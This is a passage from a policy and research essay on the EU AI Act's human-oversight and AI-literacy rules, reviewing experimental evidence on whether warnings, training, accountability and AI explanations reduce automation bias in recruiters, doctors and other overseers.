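Laux and Ruschemeier propose putting something similar in the harmonised standards. A clause would refer to the current state of research on human-AI interaction, covering all relevant biases, and providers (ideally deployers too) would have to keep up with that research. Testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias would be the "gold standard", but they doubt that legislators or standards bodies want to impose the expense. A checklist verified by psychologists would be cheaper. They chose the standards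 because they thought the EU was unlikely to amend the Act soon. The EU amended it a year later, but the preamble to the amending regulation does not mention automation bias.

### Systems said only to support a human judgement

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, and Article 6(3) exempts some systems that would otherwise count as high-risk because of their use. A system qualifies if it is intended for one of four kinds of task:

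- a narrow procedural task;
- improving the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless there is proper human review;
- preparing for an assessment.

The provider judges for itself whether its system qualifies. It must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, but no authority checks the assessment before the system is sold.

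Laux and Ruschemeier see a gap in the exemption, because people can over-rely on a tool even if its provider presents it as mere support for human judgement. If the tool is exempt, the rule on automation bias in Article 14(4)(b) does not apply to it. They suggest that providers be required to address that rule in the self-assessment before claiming the exemption.

The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 close much of this gap. Human involvement does not change a system's purpose, so it does not affect whether the system falls within a listed use. It can matter for the exemption, but only as evidence that the system's task is procedural, preparatory or an improvement of finished work. A provider therefore cannot escape high-risk status just by requiring a person to take part. The Commission also reads the four conditions narrowly, treating scores and rankings as more than a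 narrow procedural task and a specific recommendation about a case as more than preparation.

A recruitment tool that labels applicants "low fit" therefore fails both conditions, even if the recruiter makes every final decision. Profiling also always rules out the exemption, and this tool profiles applicants by using personal data to evaluate things such as their ability to do a job. A tool that only converted CVs into a common format could qualify.

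The exemption condition on past decisions still leaves some room for automation bias. For example, a system might compare officials' completed benefit decisions with earlier ones and flag the unusual ones for a second look. The Commission accepts a similar system as a candidate for exemption. It interprets "proper" review as meaningful and comprehensive, and expects the reviewer to reconsider everything that went into the original decision. The system should also provide information about each discrepancy rather than only flag it. But an official who sees that a decision departs from the usual pattern may change it to fit without reconsidering the case, which is automation bias. Once the system is exempt, the Act's high-risk duties no longer apply to its provider or deployer, so Articles 14 and 26(2) do not help to ensure the proper review on which the exemption depends.

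Authorities can reclassify a system and penalise a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. The 2026 amendment simplifies what providers of exempt systems must register, so authorities will have only modest public information to start from. Providers must still document their assessment, and authorities can ask to see it.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. The law firm Jones Day nevertheless expects them to become a benchmark for market surveillance authorities, according to its briefing *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026). *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, gave the end of 2026 as the date for adopting the final version. The European Commission does not appear to have published it by early December. The Commission also plans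 separate guidelines on how to comply with the high-risk requirements, which would be the natural place to explain what Article 14's provision on awareness of automation bias requires.

### AI literacy after the 2026 amendment

The literacy duty in Article 4 covers all AI systems, so it still applies where Article 6(3) removes the other duties. Before the 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Article 4 AI literacy* (2024) required providers and deployers to ensure sufficient literacy only "to their best extent". This was already a duty of effort, but the effort had to aim at a sufficient level, so an authority could ask what level was sufficient for an official who reviewed flagged benefit decisions and whether the employer had done its best to reach it.

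The weaker duty that replaced it has no such target. Employers must still consider their staff's knowledge and training, the context of use and the people affected. In return for the weaker duty, the European Commission must now publish practical examples of compliance, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which advises on the Act, must adopt recommendations with common objectives.

For high-risk systems, Article 26(2) partly makes up for this loss. But if the system is exempt, Article 26(2) does not cover the official who reviews the flagged benefit decisions. The exemption assumes that she reviews each case properly, but her employer could satisfy Article 4 with a general AI course that never mentions automation bias.

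## Whether warnings, training and accountability reduce automation bias

Teaching officials about automation bias might not change how they review flagged decisions. Article 14 relies on awareness as a safeguard, which makes sense only if knowing about the bias helps people resist it. Researchers have tested this since the 1990s, at first in simulated cockpits and control rooms and more recently with doctors, recruiters and military cadets.

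### Telling people about the bias

Skitka's report to NASA includes a second experiment that comes close to testing the awareness duty. It used the same flying task and kind of fallible aid as the first, with 144 students who worked alone or in pairs. Some students learned in their briefing that they could check the aid's directions against the gauges, and others that they must. A third group also learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them.

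Students told only that they could check followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong directions. Those told that they had to check followed 3.31, a difference that was not statistically significant. Those who had also just heard an explanation of the bias followed 2.59, or 43%, significantly fewer than either of the other groups. The explanation had no significant effect on omissions. Across all conditions, students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events.

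Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" with every direction, similar to a banner a recruiter might see above a ranking. The prompt did not reduce either kind of error. Adding a second crew member did not help either, but that person also had multiplication problems to solve, so the result is weak evidence about whether requiring two officers to each confirm a face match would reduce errors.

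The experiment tested whether awareness helps people recognise a particular error, and it made that error easy to recognise. Students could tell whether the aid was right by looking at the gauges, whereas a recruiter may still be unsure after reading a whole CV. Skitka did not measure underreliance in this experiment, so it is unclear whether the explanation also led students to ignore correct directions.

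In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects beginners and experts, individuals and teams, and that it "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Skitka's result is compatible with this, because her explanation reduced errors without preventing them. The review covers older forms of automation, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the bias persists with AI tools, including in medical diagnosis. The strength of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

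### Warning people about a particular system

A warning can also describe a known defect in the system, as good instructions for use would. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) tested how professionals respond to such a warning. The researchers, most of them at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose between two applicants for a job or loan twelve times. One group decided without AI advice, a second had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told the third group that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate.

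The professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Without AI they had somewhat favoured women, and with the fair AI this preference disappeared. With the generic AI they discriminated against women and Italians, even though they had received a correct, specific disclosure and could see how much weight the AI gave to each characteristic. The experiment had no group that used the generic AI without the warning, so the warning may have prevented some further discrimination.

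Gaudeul and colleagues nevertheless attribute their results to algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Participants chose the applicant whom the AI preferred only about 55% of the time, even when the difference in grades was 2. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants performed, and most would have earned significantly more by always following either AI. They therefore relied on the AI too little to maximise their pay, but enough for its discrimination to affect their choices. This is underreliance if "right" advice means advice that picks the better performer, which is all the pay rewarded, but overreliance if it means advice that treats applicants equally.

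The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the experiment that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

### Training in the limits of AI

Training can be much more extensive than a warning. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a study of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models. The course covered what the models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically. Each doctor then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for half of the doctors.

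An expert panel that did not know which doctors had received the errors scored their reasoning. Doctors given unaltered advice averaged 84.9% and those given flawed advice 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, doctors given flawed advice scored about 28 points lower on those cases. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably larger.

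The trial shows that doctors who understand how language models fail can still miss a plausible error in a particular case. Untrained doctors might have done worse, but the trial could not test this because every doctor had taken the course. The researchers also did not report how often doctors rejected correct recommendations, so it is unclear whether the course had made them too sceptical of good advice.

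Evidence from the military is more encouraging. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. West Point teaches its cadets about AI and decision-making under pressure. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The main comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as age, AI background and skill in the practice rounds.

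Training is only one possible reason for this difference. West Point selects its students, and the cadets took the test in 2025, three years after the public did. Finding out how much of the difference training caused would require assigning it randomly, as Skitka did with her briefings. Neither this study nor the one in Pakistan did that.

Kahn and colleagues also conclude that cadets underrelied on AI about as much as the public did, rejecting correct advice in 44.4% of rounds against 45.1%. These figures are hard to interpret because the analysis counts advice as rejected whenever a participant did not switch answers, and it seems to include participants whose first answer already agreed with the advice. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, there should be about 524 rounds with AI advice. The analysis covers 516, so it can hardly have excluded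 the cases of agreement. It therefore remains unclear whether the cadets' resistance to wrong advice also led them to miss any right answers.

The cadets also changed their answers more often when told that their adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) than when told that it was still being tested (4.6%). Members of the public changed theirs about equally often in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). The description did not predict whether the advice was right in this experiment, but a description in real instructions for use should. Training may therefore help people use what a provider discloses, even if it does not help them notice mistakes in a system's output.

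### Letting people see the system fail

An employer can let people see a system fail instead of telling them that it can. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared the two approaches in a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers told all 24 engineering students (they later excluded one) that the aid could fail, and warned them to cross-check. For half of the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training.

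In the test that followed, the aid diagnosed nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned that the aid could fail, 80% also missed it, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid fail in training. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the rates were almost the same, at 22% and 18%. Seeing the aid fail once during the test seems to have taught the first group what the second had learned in training.

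The effect did not carry over to a different kind of failure. At the end of the test, the aid raised an alarm correctly but gave a wrong diagnosis. About 74% of the students followed that diagnosis, split almost equally between the two groups. Students who had seen the aid miss faults watched the system more closely when there was no alarm, but they did not check the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment of the same type in which the aid gave false diagnoses during training. Those students later checked diagnoses more carefully, but were no more watchful when there was no alarm.

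This means that the planted errors in the "forced error" mode that the Spanish agency AESIA recommends should cover each function of the system. A recruiter who has practised on wrong "low fit" labels may learn to question labels but still overlook a forged certificate that the tool failed to flag. However, the experiment had small samples, and it does not show how long the effect lasts because the test began soon after the training.

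A fifth of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had looked at all the information they needed to prove it wrong, but had not recognised what it meant. Logs of the pages a recruiter opens would not record this kind of failure. The researchers did not count correct diagnoses that students rejected, so this experiment, like Skitka's, did not measure underreliance.

### Experience with the task

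Knowing the task well may protect people better than knowing about automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

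In a more recent experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms (dangerous bulges in blood vessels) in 20 brain scans, with and without AI. The table compares how often they rated a scan as unremarkable without AI and when the AI had marked an aneurysm that was not there.

| Readers | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated unremarkable, no AI | Brain scans rated unremarkable, false AI finding |
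|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The mammogram figures also suggest how often readers underrely on correct suggestions. When the suggestion was right, readers still chose a different rating about one time in five, and the most experienced did so slightly less often than the others. Experience made them better at rejecting wrong suggestions without making them reject more of the right ones. A warning would have to do the same to be sure of improving decisions. But even the most experienced readers rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

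Neither experiment shows how often such errors occur in a hospital. A hospital would probably soon stop using a product that was wrong in 30% of cases, and over months of use doctors might become more suspicious of it or less attentive. In the aneurysm experiment, each level of experience had only 30 readings of scans with a false AI finding, so a larger sample could easily change the result that very experienced readers were unaffected.

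Research on online volunteers and students may also exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported the bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that matched their own work. Most of the nine tested either experts on unfamiliar tasks or paid online workers, who had little stake in the answer and earned more by finishing quickly. When experts did show the bias on their real tasks, it was much weaker. The mammogram readers are a clear exception, so expertise does not always prevent strong bias. Still, an employer that wants to reduce overreliance might achieve more by assigning experienced recruiters to oversee the tool than by sending new ones on a course about AI.

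### Making people answerable for the outcome

Accountability might give people a reason to check the automation. Mosier and colleagues tested this in their experiment with airline-type cockpits and found that imposing accountability on pilots did not significantly change their performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. This may be because more conscientious pilots both feel more accountable and check more, in which case an employer could not produce the same effect by issuing a rule.

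Other experiments found that accountability helped. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found less automation bias among students who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Those with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, but this difference disappeared among students who were accountable for their results. Mistakes included both accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice, so the improvement did not come at the expense of overall accuracy.

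A possible explanation is that automation makes people feel less responsible. In Skitka's first flying experiment, students who felt that the aid had taken over some of their responsibility followed more of its wrong directions. The correlation was strong (0.66), but it does not show which caused the other.

The effect of accountability depends on what an employer holds people accountable for. A recruiter who has to justify every bad hire has a reason to question "high fit" labels, but not "low fit" ones, because nobody finds out how a rejected applicant would have performed. If the recruiter's manager mainly counts applications processed, accountability will make the recruiter check less. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of their participants, who saw themselves as representatives of their employer and put the company's interests above their own view of fairness. Accountability to an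 employer may therefore do little for the fundamental rights that Article 14 is meant to protect. The interviewees also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

### Workload, effort and order of information

Being aware of automation bias helps little when someone has no attention to spare. According to Parasuraman and Manzey, people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention, and simple practice does not fix this. The students in Skitka's experiment had to track a moving target while they watched the gauges, which may be one reason they missed so much.

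It is less certain that time pressure makes people follow wrong advice more often. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, notes that earlier findings conflict and suggests that the effect may depend on the task.

The effort needed to correct a mistake has a clearer effect. *Bias in the Loop* describes a randomised experiment in which people reviewed AI suggestions in a data-labelling task. Some only had to flag an error, while others also had to type in the correct value. Those who had to type made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions. The experiment had 2,784 participants, according to the International AI Safety Report, so it is much stronger evidence than the small laboratory studies. It concerns the last step, acting on an error, although people who expect extra work may also look for errors less carefully. A recruitment tool creates the same problem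 if it asks recruiters for a written reason when they override a label but not when they accept it.

Participants' attitudes towards AI predicted their performance better than any demographic characteristic. Sceptical participants found more errors and were also more accurate overall, so they were not just rejecting everything. But the researchers measured these attitudes rather than changing them, so making an enthusiastic recruiter more sceptical might not make him as good at spotting errors.

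*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a paper from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports an experiment in which laypeople and doctors deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. The effect on doctors was particularly strong when a language model's explanation came first. This is a reason for interfaces to ask users to decide before they see the AI's answer. A recruiter who sees "low fit" before opening a CV may defer more to that rating, and knowing about automation bias does not change the order in which he sees them.

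### What a duty limited to awareness can achieve

In Skitka's experiment, explaining automation bias to participants reduced the number of wrong automated directions they followed by about a third. A briefing that reduced a recruiter's overreliance by a similar amount would improve his decisions only if it did not also make him reject much more correct advice. The experiment did not measure that effect.

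A briefing on automation bias is cheap, and the evidence is good enough to justify giving one, but too weak for an authority to assume that briefed overseers are overseeing the system effectively. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, attributes the bias to users, technical design and organisations. A duty of awareness addresses only users, so it does not change how much work it takes to correct a label, whether the label appears before the CV, or which mistakes the recruiter has to answer for.

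If courts decide that awareness of automation bias is enough, a provider could explain the bias well and still sell a tool that lets recruiters accept a label with one click but makes them fill in a form to override it.

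## Whether explanations help people reject wrong AI advice

An explanation can tell a recruiter something about a particular applicant, which a general warning about automation bias cannot. Suppose the tool shows that an applicant's three-year career break took 14 points off her score. The recruiter might decide that this is a poor reason to reject her and move her up the list. The Spanish agency AESIA wants high-risk systems to explain individual outputs. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration has called for models whose logic clinicians can review, according to Malcom and Smith in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. These expectations make sense as safeguards against error only if seeing the reasons helps people tell right advice from wrong, and in most experiments it did not.

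### Four ways an explanation can seem to work

Studies of explanations measure different things, and a success on one measure can look like a success on all of them.

| Outcome | What researchers measure | What it would mean for the recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Ratings of trust, usefulness or confidence | He likes seeing reasons for a label |
| Understanding | Whether people can predict the system's output | He can guess which label a CV will get |
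| Agreement | How often people's final answers match the AI's | He follows the labels more often |
| Correct decisions | How often people's final answers are right | He shortlists more of the right applicants |

Explanations can increase people's trust and understanding without helping them make correct decisions, and only correct decisions show that a safeguard works. In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable a system is and how much people trust it. But people can also trust wrong advice. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), interfaces that explained the AI's advice improved users' understanding and trust, and the researchers think these improvements partly account for an increase in overreliance.

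People can also understand a system without knowing whether its answers are right. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) distinguishes "simulatability" (whether an explanation helps people predict what a model will do) from "verifiability" (whether it helps them judge a given answer). A recruiter who knows that a hiring tool penalises career breaks can predict perfectly how it will label an applicant and still not know whether the applicant could do the job.

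### People who could see the formula corrected it less

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested both understanding and error correction in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple statistical model that used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some saw a "clear" model with its formula displayed, and others saw only the model's predictions. The clear and opaque versions made the same predictions, so any difference in people's estimates came from the presentation.

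People who saw the clear two-feature model were the best at predicting its output. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people who saw the opaque eight-feature model, although everyone would have done better by simply accepting the predictions. Participants then saw an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model overpriced it because it added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see this in the formula corrected the price less than people who could not.

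The likely reason is that the formula distracted them from the apartment. In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Their estimates improved, and the disadvantage of the clear model essentially disappeared. The disadvantage was also absent in the third experiment, where people wrote their own estimates before they saw the model. A note that a CV is unlike those the tool was trained on might therefore help a recruiter more than a list of the tool's weightings.

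These results count against the argument that simple models make oversight easier, although they come from one model, one task and lay participants. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recommend testing whether transparency has the intended effect, and do not conclude that designers should avoid it.

### More agreement without better judgement

Earlier studies had often found that explanations made people's decisions more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and people with the AI 75%. When the gap is this large, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often also makes them more accurate.

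Suppose a tool's labels are right 90% of the time, and a recruiter accepts 70% of them, whether they are right or wrong. His accuracy is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66%. If explanations persuade him to accept 85% of right and wrong labels alike, his accuracy rises to 78%. But he is no better at telling good labels from bad, and his overreliance, the share of wrong labels he accepts, has risen from 70% to 85%. If the tool were right only half the time, his accuracy would be 50% both before and after the explanations.

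Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the AI and the people were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, or to answer reasoning questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). About 100 people completed each version of each task. Everyone who had AI help saw the AI's recommendation and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a short written argument for the LSAT questions.

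On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Together they reached 89% without explanations and 88% with them. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks (beer reviews, book reviews and LSAT questions), even when an expert had written them. On the beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, these explanations seemed to help when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could spot those mistakes anyway.

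The researchers also tried an adaptive version, which gave the case for a second answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less in those cases, as intended, but they still had to work out which answer was right, and their overall accuracy did not improve.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found a similar pattern in a larger body of evidence, 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64, measured in standard deviations) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). Neither explaining the AI's advice nor showing its confidence made a significant difference to either comparison.

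People and AI working together did outperform either alone when the people were better than the AI. In one bird identification task, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. If so, an overseer's skill at the task matters more than the AI's explanations.

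The same three researchers have since built *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a meta-analysis in which AI agents find the studies and extract the data. Across 420 papers on generative AI, combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two partners (*g* = −0.35). Explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. This is the most favourable result for explanations in either meta-analysis, but it would also occur if explanations just made people agree more with an AI that was better than they were. The paper reports no similar advantage for explanations when combinations are compared with the better partner. The researchers treat the result as exploratory, and the experiments with and without explanations may differ in other ways.

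### Making people think before they see the advice

People may fail to benefit from explanations because they barely read them. Buçinca and colleagues tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), which analysed data from 199 online participants. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions and was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates. The explanation included a list of the ingredients it had recognised, so participants could spot a mistake, such as missing rice, by comparing the list with the photograph.

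Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three interfaces meant to make them think, which required them to decide first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing the suggestion.

| | No AI | Immediate explanation | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient chosen, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient chosen, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
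| Wrong suggestion followed | – | 64% | 48% |

Making people think reduced overreliance but barely changed how often they were right overall. Their gains on meals where the AI was wrong must have been mostly offset by losses on meals where it was right. No group saw suggestions without explanations, so the fall from 49% to 8% shows the harm done by wrong advice and its explanation together, not by the explanation alone. The fall does show that an explanation containing evidence of a mistake is a weak safeguard if people do not look at it.

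The more participants trusted an interface and wanted to use it, the worse they tended to perform. An employer that buys the tool its recruiters like best might therefore choose the one with which they make more mistakes.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Explanations reduced overreliance on AI in a task designed to make them useful. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit of being right, so an explanation should help only if it makes checking much easier. To test this, five experiments asked a total of 731 people to find which of four exits led out of a maze. The AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted route, which passed through a wall when the AI was wrong.

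In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route did not noticeably reduce overreliance. People could solve a small maze about as easily as check the route. In the largest mazes (50-by-50 squares), tracing the highlighted line for a break was much easier than searching for the exit, and people with explanations followed fewer wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall. In medium mazes, a written version of the route ("left, up, right, up") did not reduce overreliance compared with no explanation, because following it took too much work. Higher pay for correct answers also reduced overreliance.

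The same reasoning applies to the recruiter in the earlier example, who accepted the labels of an 88% accurate tool because reading whole CVs took too much effort. If an explanation let him judge applicants just as well with a fifth of the effort, the accuracy he needed to accept labels without checking them would rise from 82% to 90%. The tool would fall short of that, so he would check its labels.

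*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Fok and Weld compare such explanations to the solution of a hard mathematical puzzle, which may take very long to find but little time to check. They sorted 29 tasks from published studies by whether the explanations let people verify the AI's answer. In all five tasks where explanations did so, people with AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. That happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three, people with AI did as well without explanations. Fok and Weld already knew the studies' results when they sorted the tasks, so the split is weaker evidence than an experiment designed to test their claim.

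Most explanations in these studies showed which features had influenced the AI's answer, which usually doesn't help people check whether the answer is right. Some answers also can't be checked at the time. If a recruitment tool marks an applicant down because she has no forklift licence, the recruiter can quickly search her CV for one. But if it predicts that she would leave within a year, neither her CV nor a chart of the factors behind the prediction can prove it wrong.

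The legal duties discussed so far do not make this distinction. Under Article 14, a provider could offer a chart of influential features as an aid to interpreting the output, even if the chart did not help a recruiter find a wrong label.

### When the explanation shows a bad reason

An explanation might reveal a bad reason for an answer even when it cannot prove the answer right. The recruiter, for example, might see that a career break lowered the applicant's score. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested whether explanations help in this way in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were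 to be causes.

Some of the AI predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. According to Malcom and Smith, one of these models gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap showing which parts of the X-ray the model had based its prediction on. For the biased models, the heatmap could highlight signs of age, such as low bone density, that are irrelevant to diagnosing pneumonia.

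| | Change from 73.0% accuracy without AI, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model, no explanation | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased models, and this difference was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the heatmaps may have helped somewhat. Even a gain of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without AI. In a case described by e-HAIL, a health AI group at the University of Michigan, some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it, even though the heatmap marked areas outside the lungs.

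A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a model's prediction, but not how they influenced it. To use it, a clinician has to notice that the highlighted area is irrelevant, infer that the model is relying on the patient's age and then disregard the prediction. A sentence such as "this prediction rests mainly on the patient's age" might have worked better, but the experiment did not test one.

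A smaller study also found little benefit from image explanations. According to *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans and were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with predictions and explanations. The gain from adding explanations was not significant.

### Answers, arguments and sources from language models

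Language models usually give fluent explanations of their answers without being asked. These explanations give reasons why an answer is correct, but may not describe how the model produced it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 US adults difficult factual questions and answers from a fictional model called Theta. Each answer was either right or wrong and came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

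The last two columns of the table weight the results by how often the AI is right, assuming people would behave the same way in each case.

| Answer came with | Agreement when AI right | Agreement when AI wrong | Accuracy if AI right 50% of the time | Accuracy if AI right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
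| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations increased people's agreement with the AI's answers, both right and wrong. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, as a safeguard should. Yet if the AI were right nine times in ten, people with only explanations would make more correct decisions than people with only sources, because agreeing is usually correct when most advice is good. Laws meant to improve overall accuracy could therefore favour different designs from laws meant to catch errors.

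When participants saw only an explanation, they rated the quality of the justification at 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones, so their ratings did not indicate whether an answer was correct. The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, which made the wrong answers unusually tempting. The high rates of overreliance may therefore not apply to easier questions.

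Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. Some explanations also contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. But better models will probably contradict themselves less often, so their remaining mistakes will be harder to spot this way.

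Experiments from 2026 largely fit the view that explanations help people reject wrong advice only if they make the advice easier to check. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers against a document. Those who saw relevant passages worked faster than those who had only the full text, and about as accurately. Those who saw a language model's opinion on whether the document supported the answer were also fast, but they relied on it too much and were less accurate. Unlike the passages, the opinion was more AI advice rather than evidence they could use to judge the answer. *Justified or Just Convincing?* similarly finds that making a model's justifications easier to verify requires information from outside the model.

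*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations increased reliance on the AI without meaningfully improving accuracy. Fewer people outperformed the AI when they saw persuasive explanations than when they saw neutral ones or none.

The best recent result for explanations comes from LSAT questions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who saw a language model's explanations answered 72.5% of questions correctly, against 48.5% for those who saw only its answers and 60% for the model alone. They accepted 89.2% of the model's right answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones, the highest rates of any group, though this still left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected. Explanations suit LSAT questions because each question contains everything needed to check an argument. But Bansal and colleagues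 found no such benefit from expert explanations on the same kind of question, and the statistics in the newer study imply a sample of only 80 to 90 people.

Stating uncertainty is a simpler alternative to explaining an answer. *Is That Clear?* (2026) summarizes earlier research which found that people rely less on a language model's answers when it expresses doubt in the first person. This lower reliance improves decisions only if the model expresses doubt mainly when it is wrong. In the LSAT experiment, people who saw the model's probabilities answered 47.0% of the questions correctly, slightly fewer than those who saw only its answers.

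### Whether the laboratory understates the benefit

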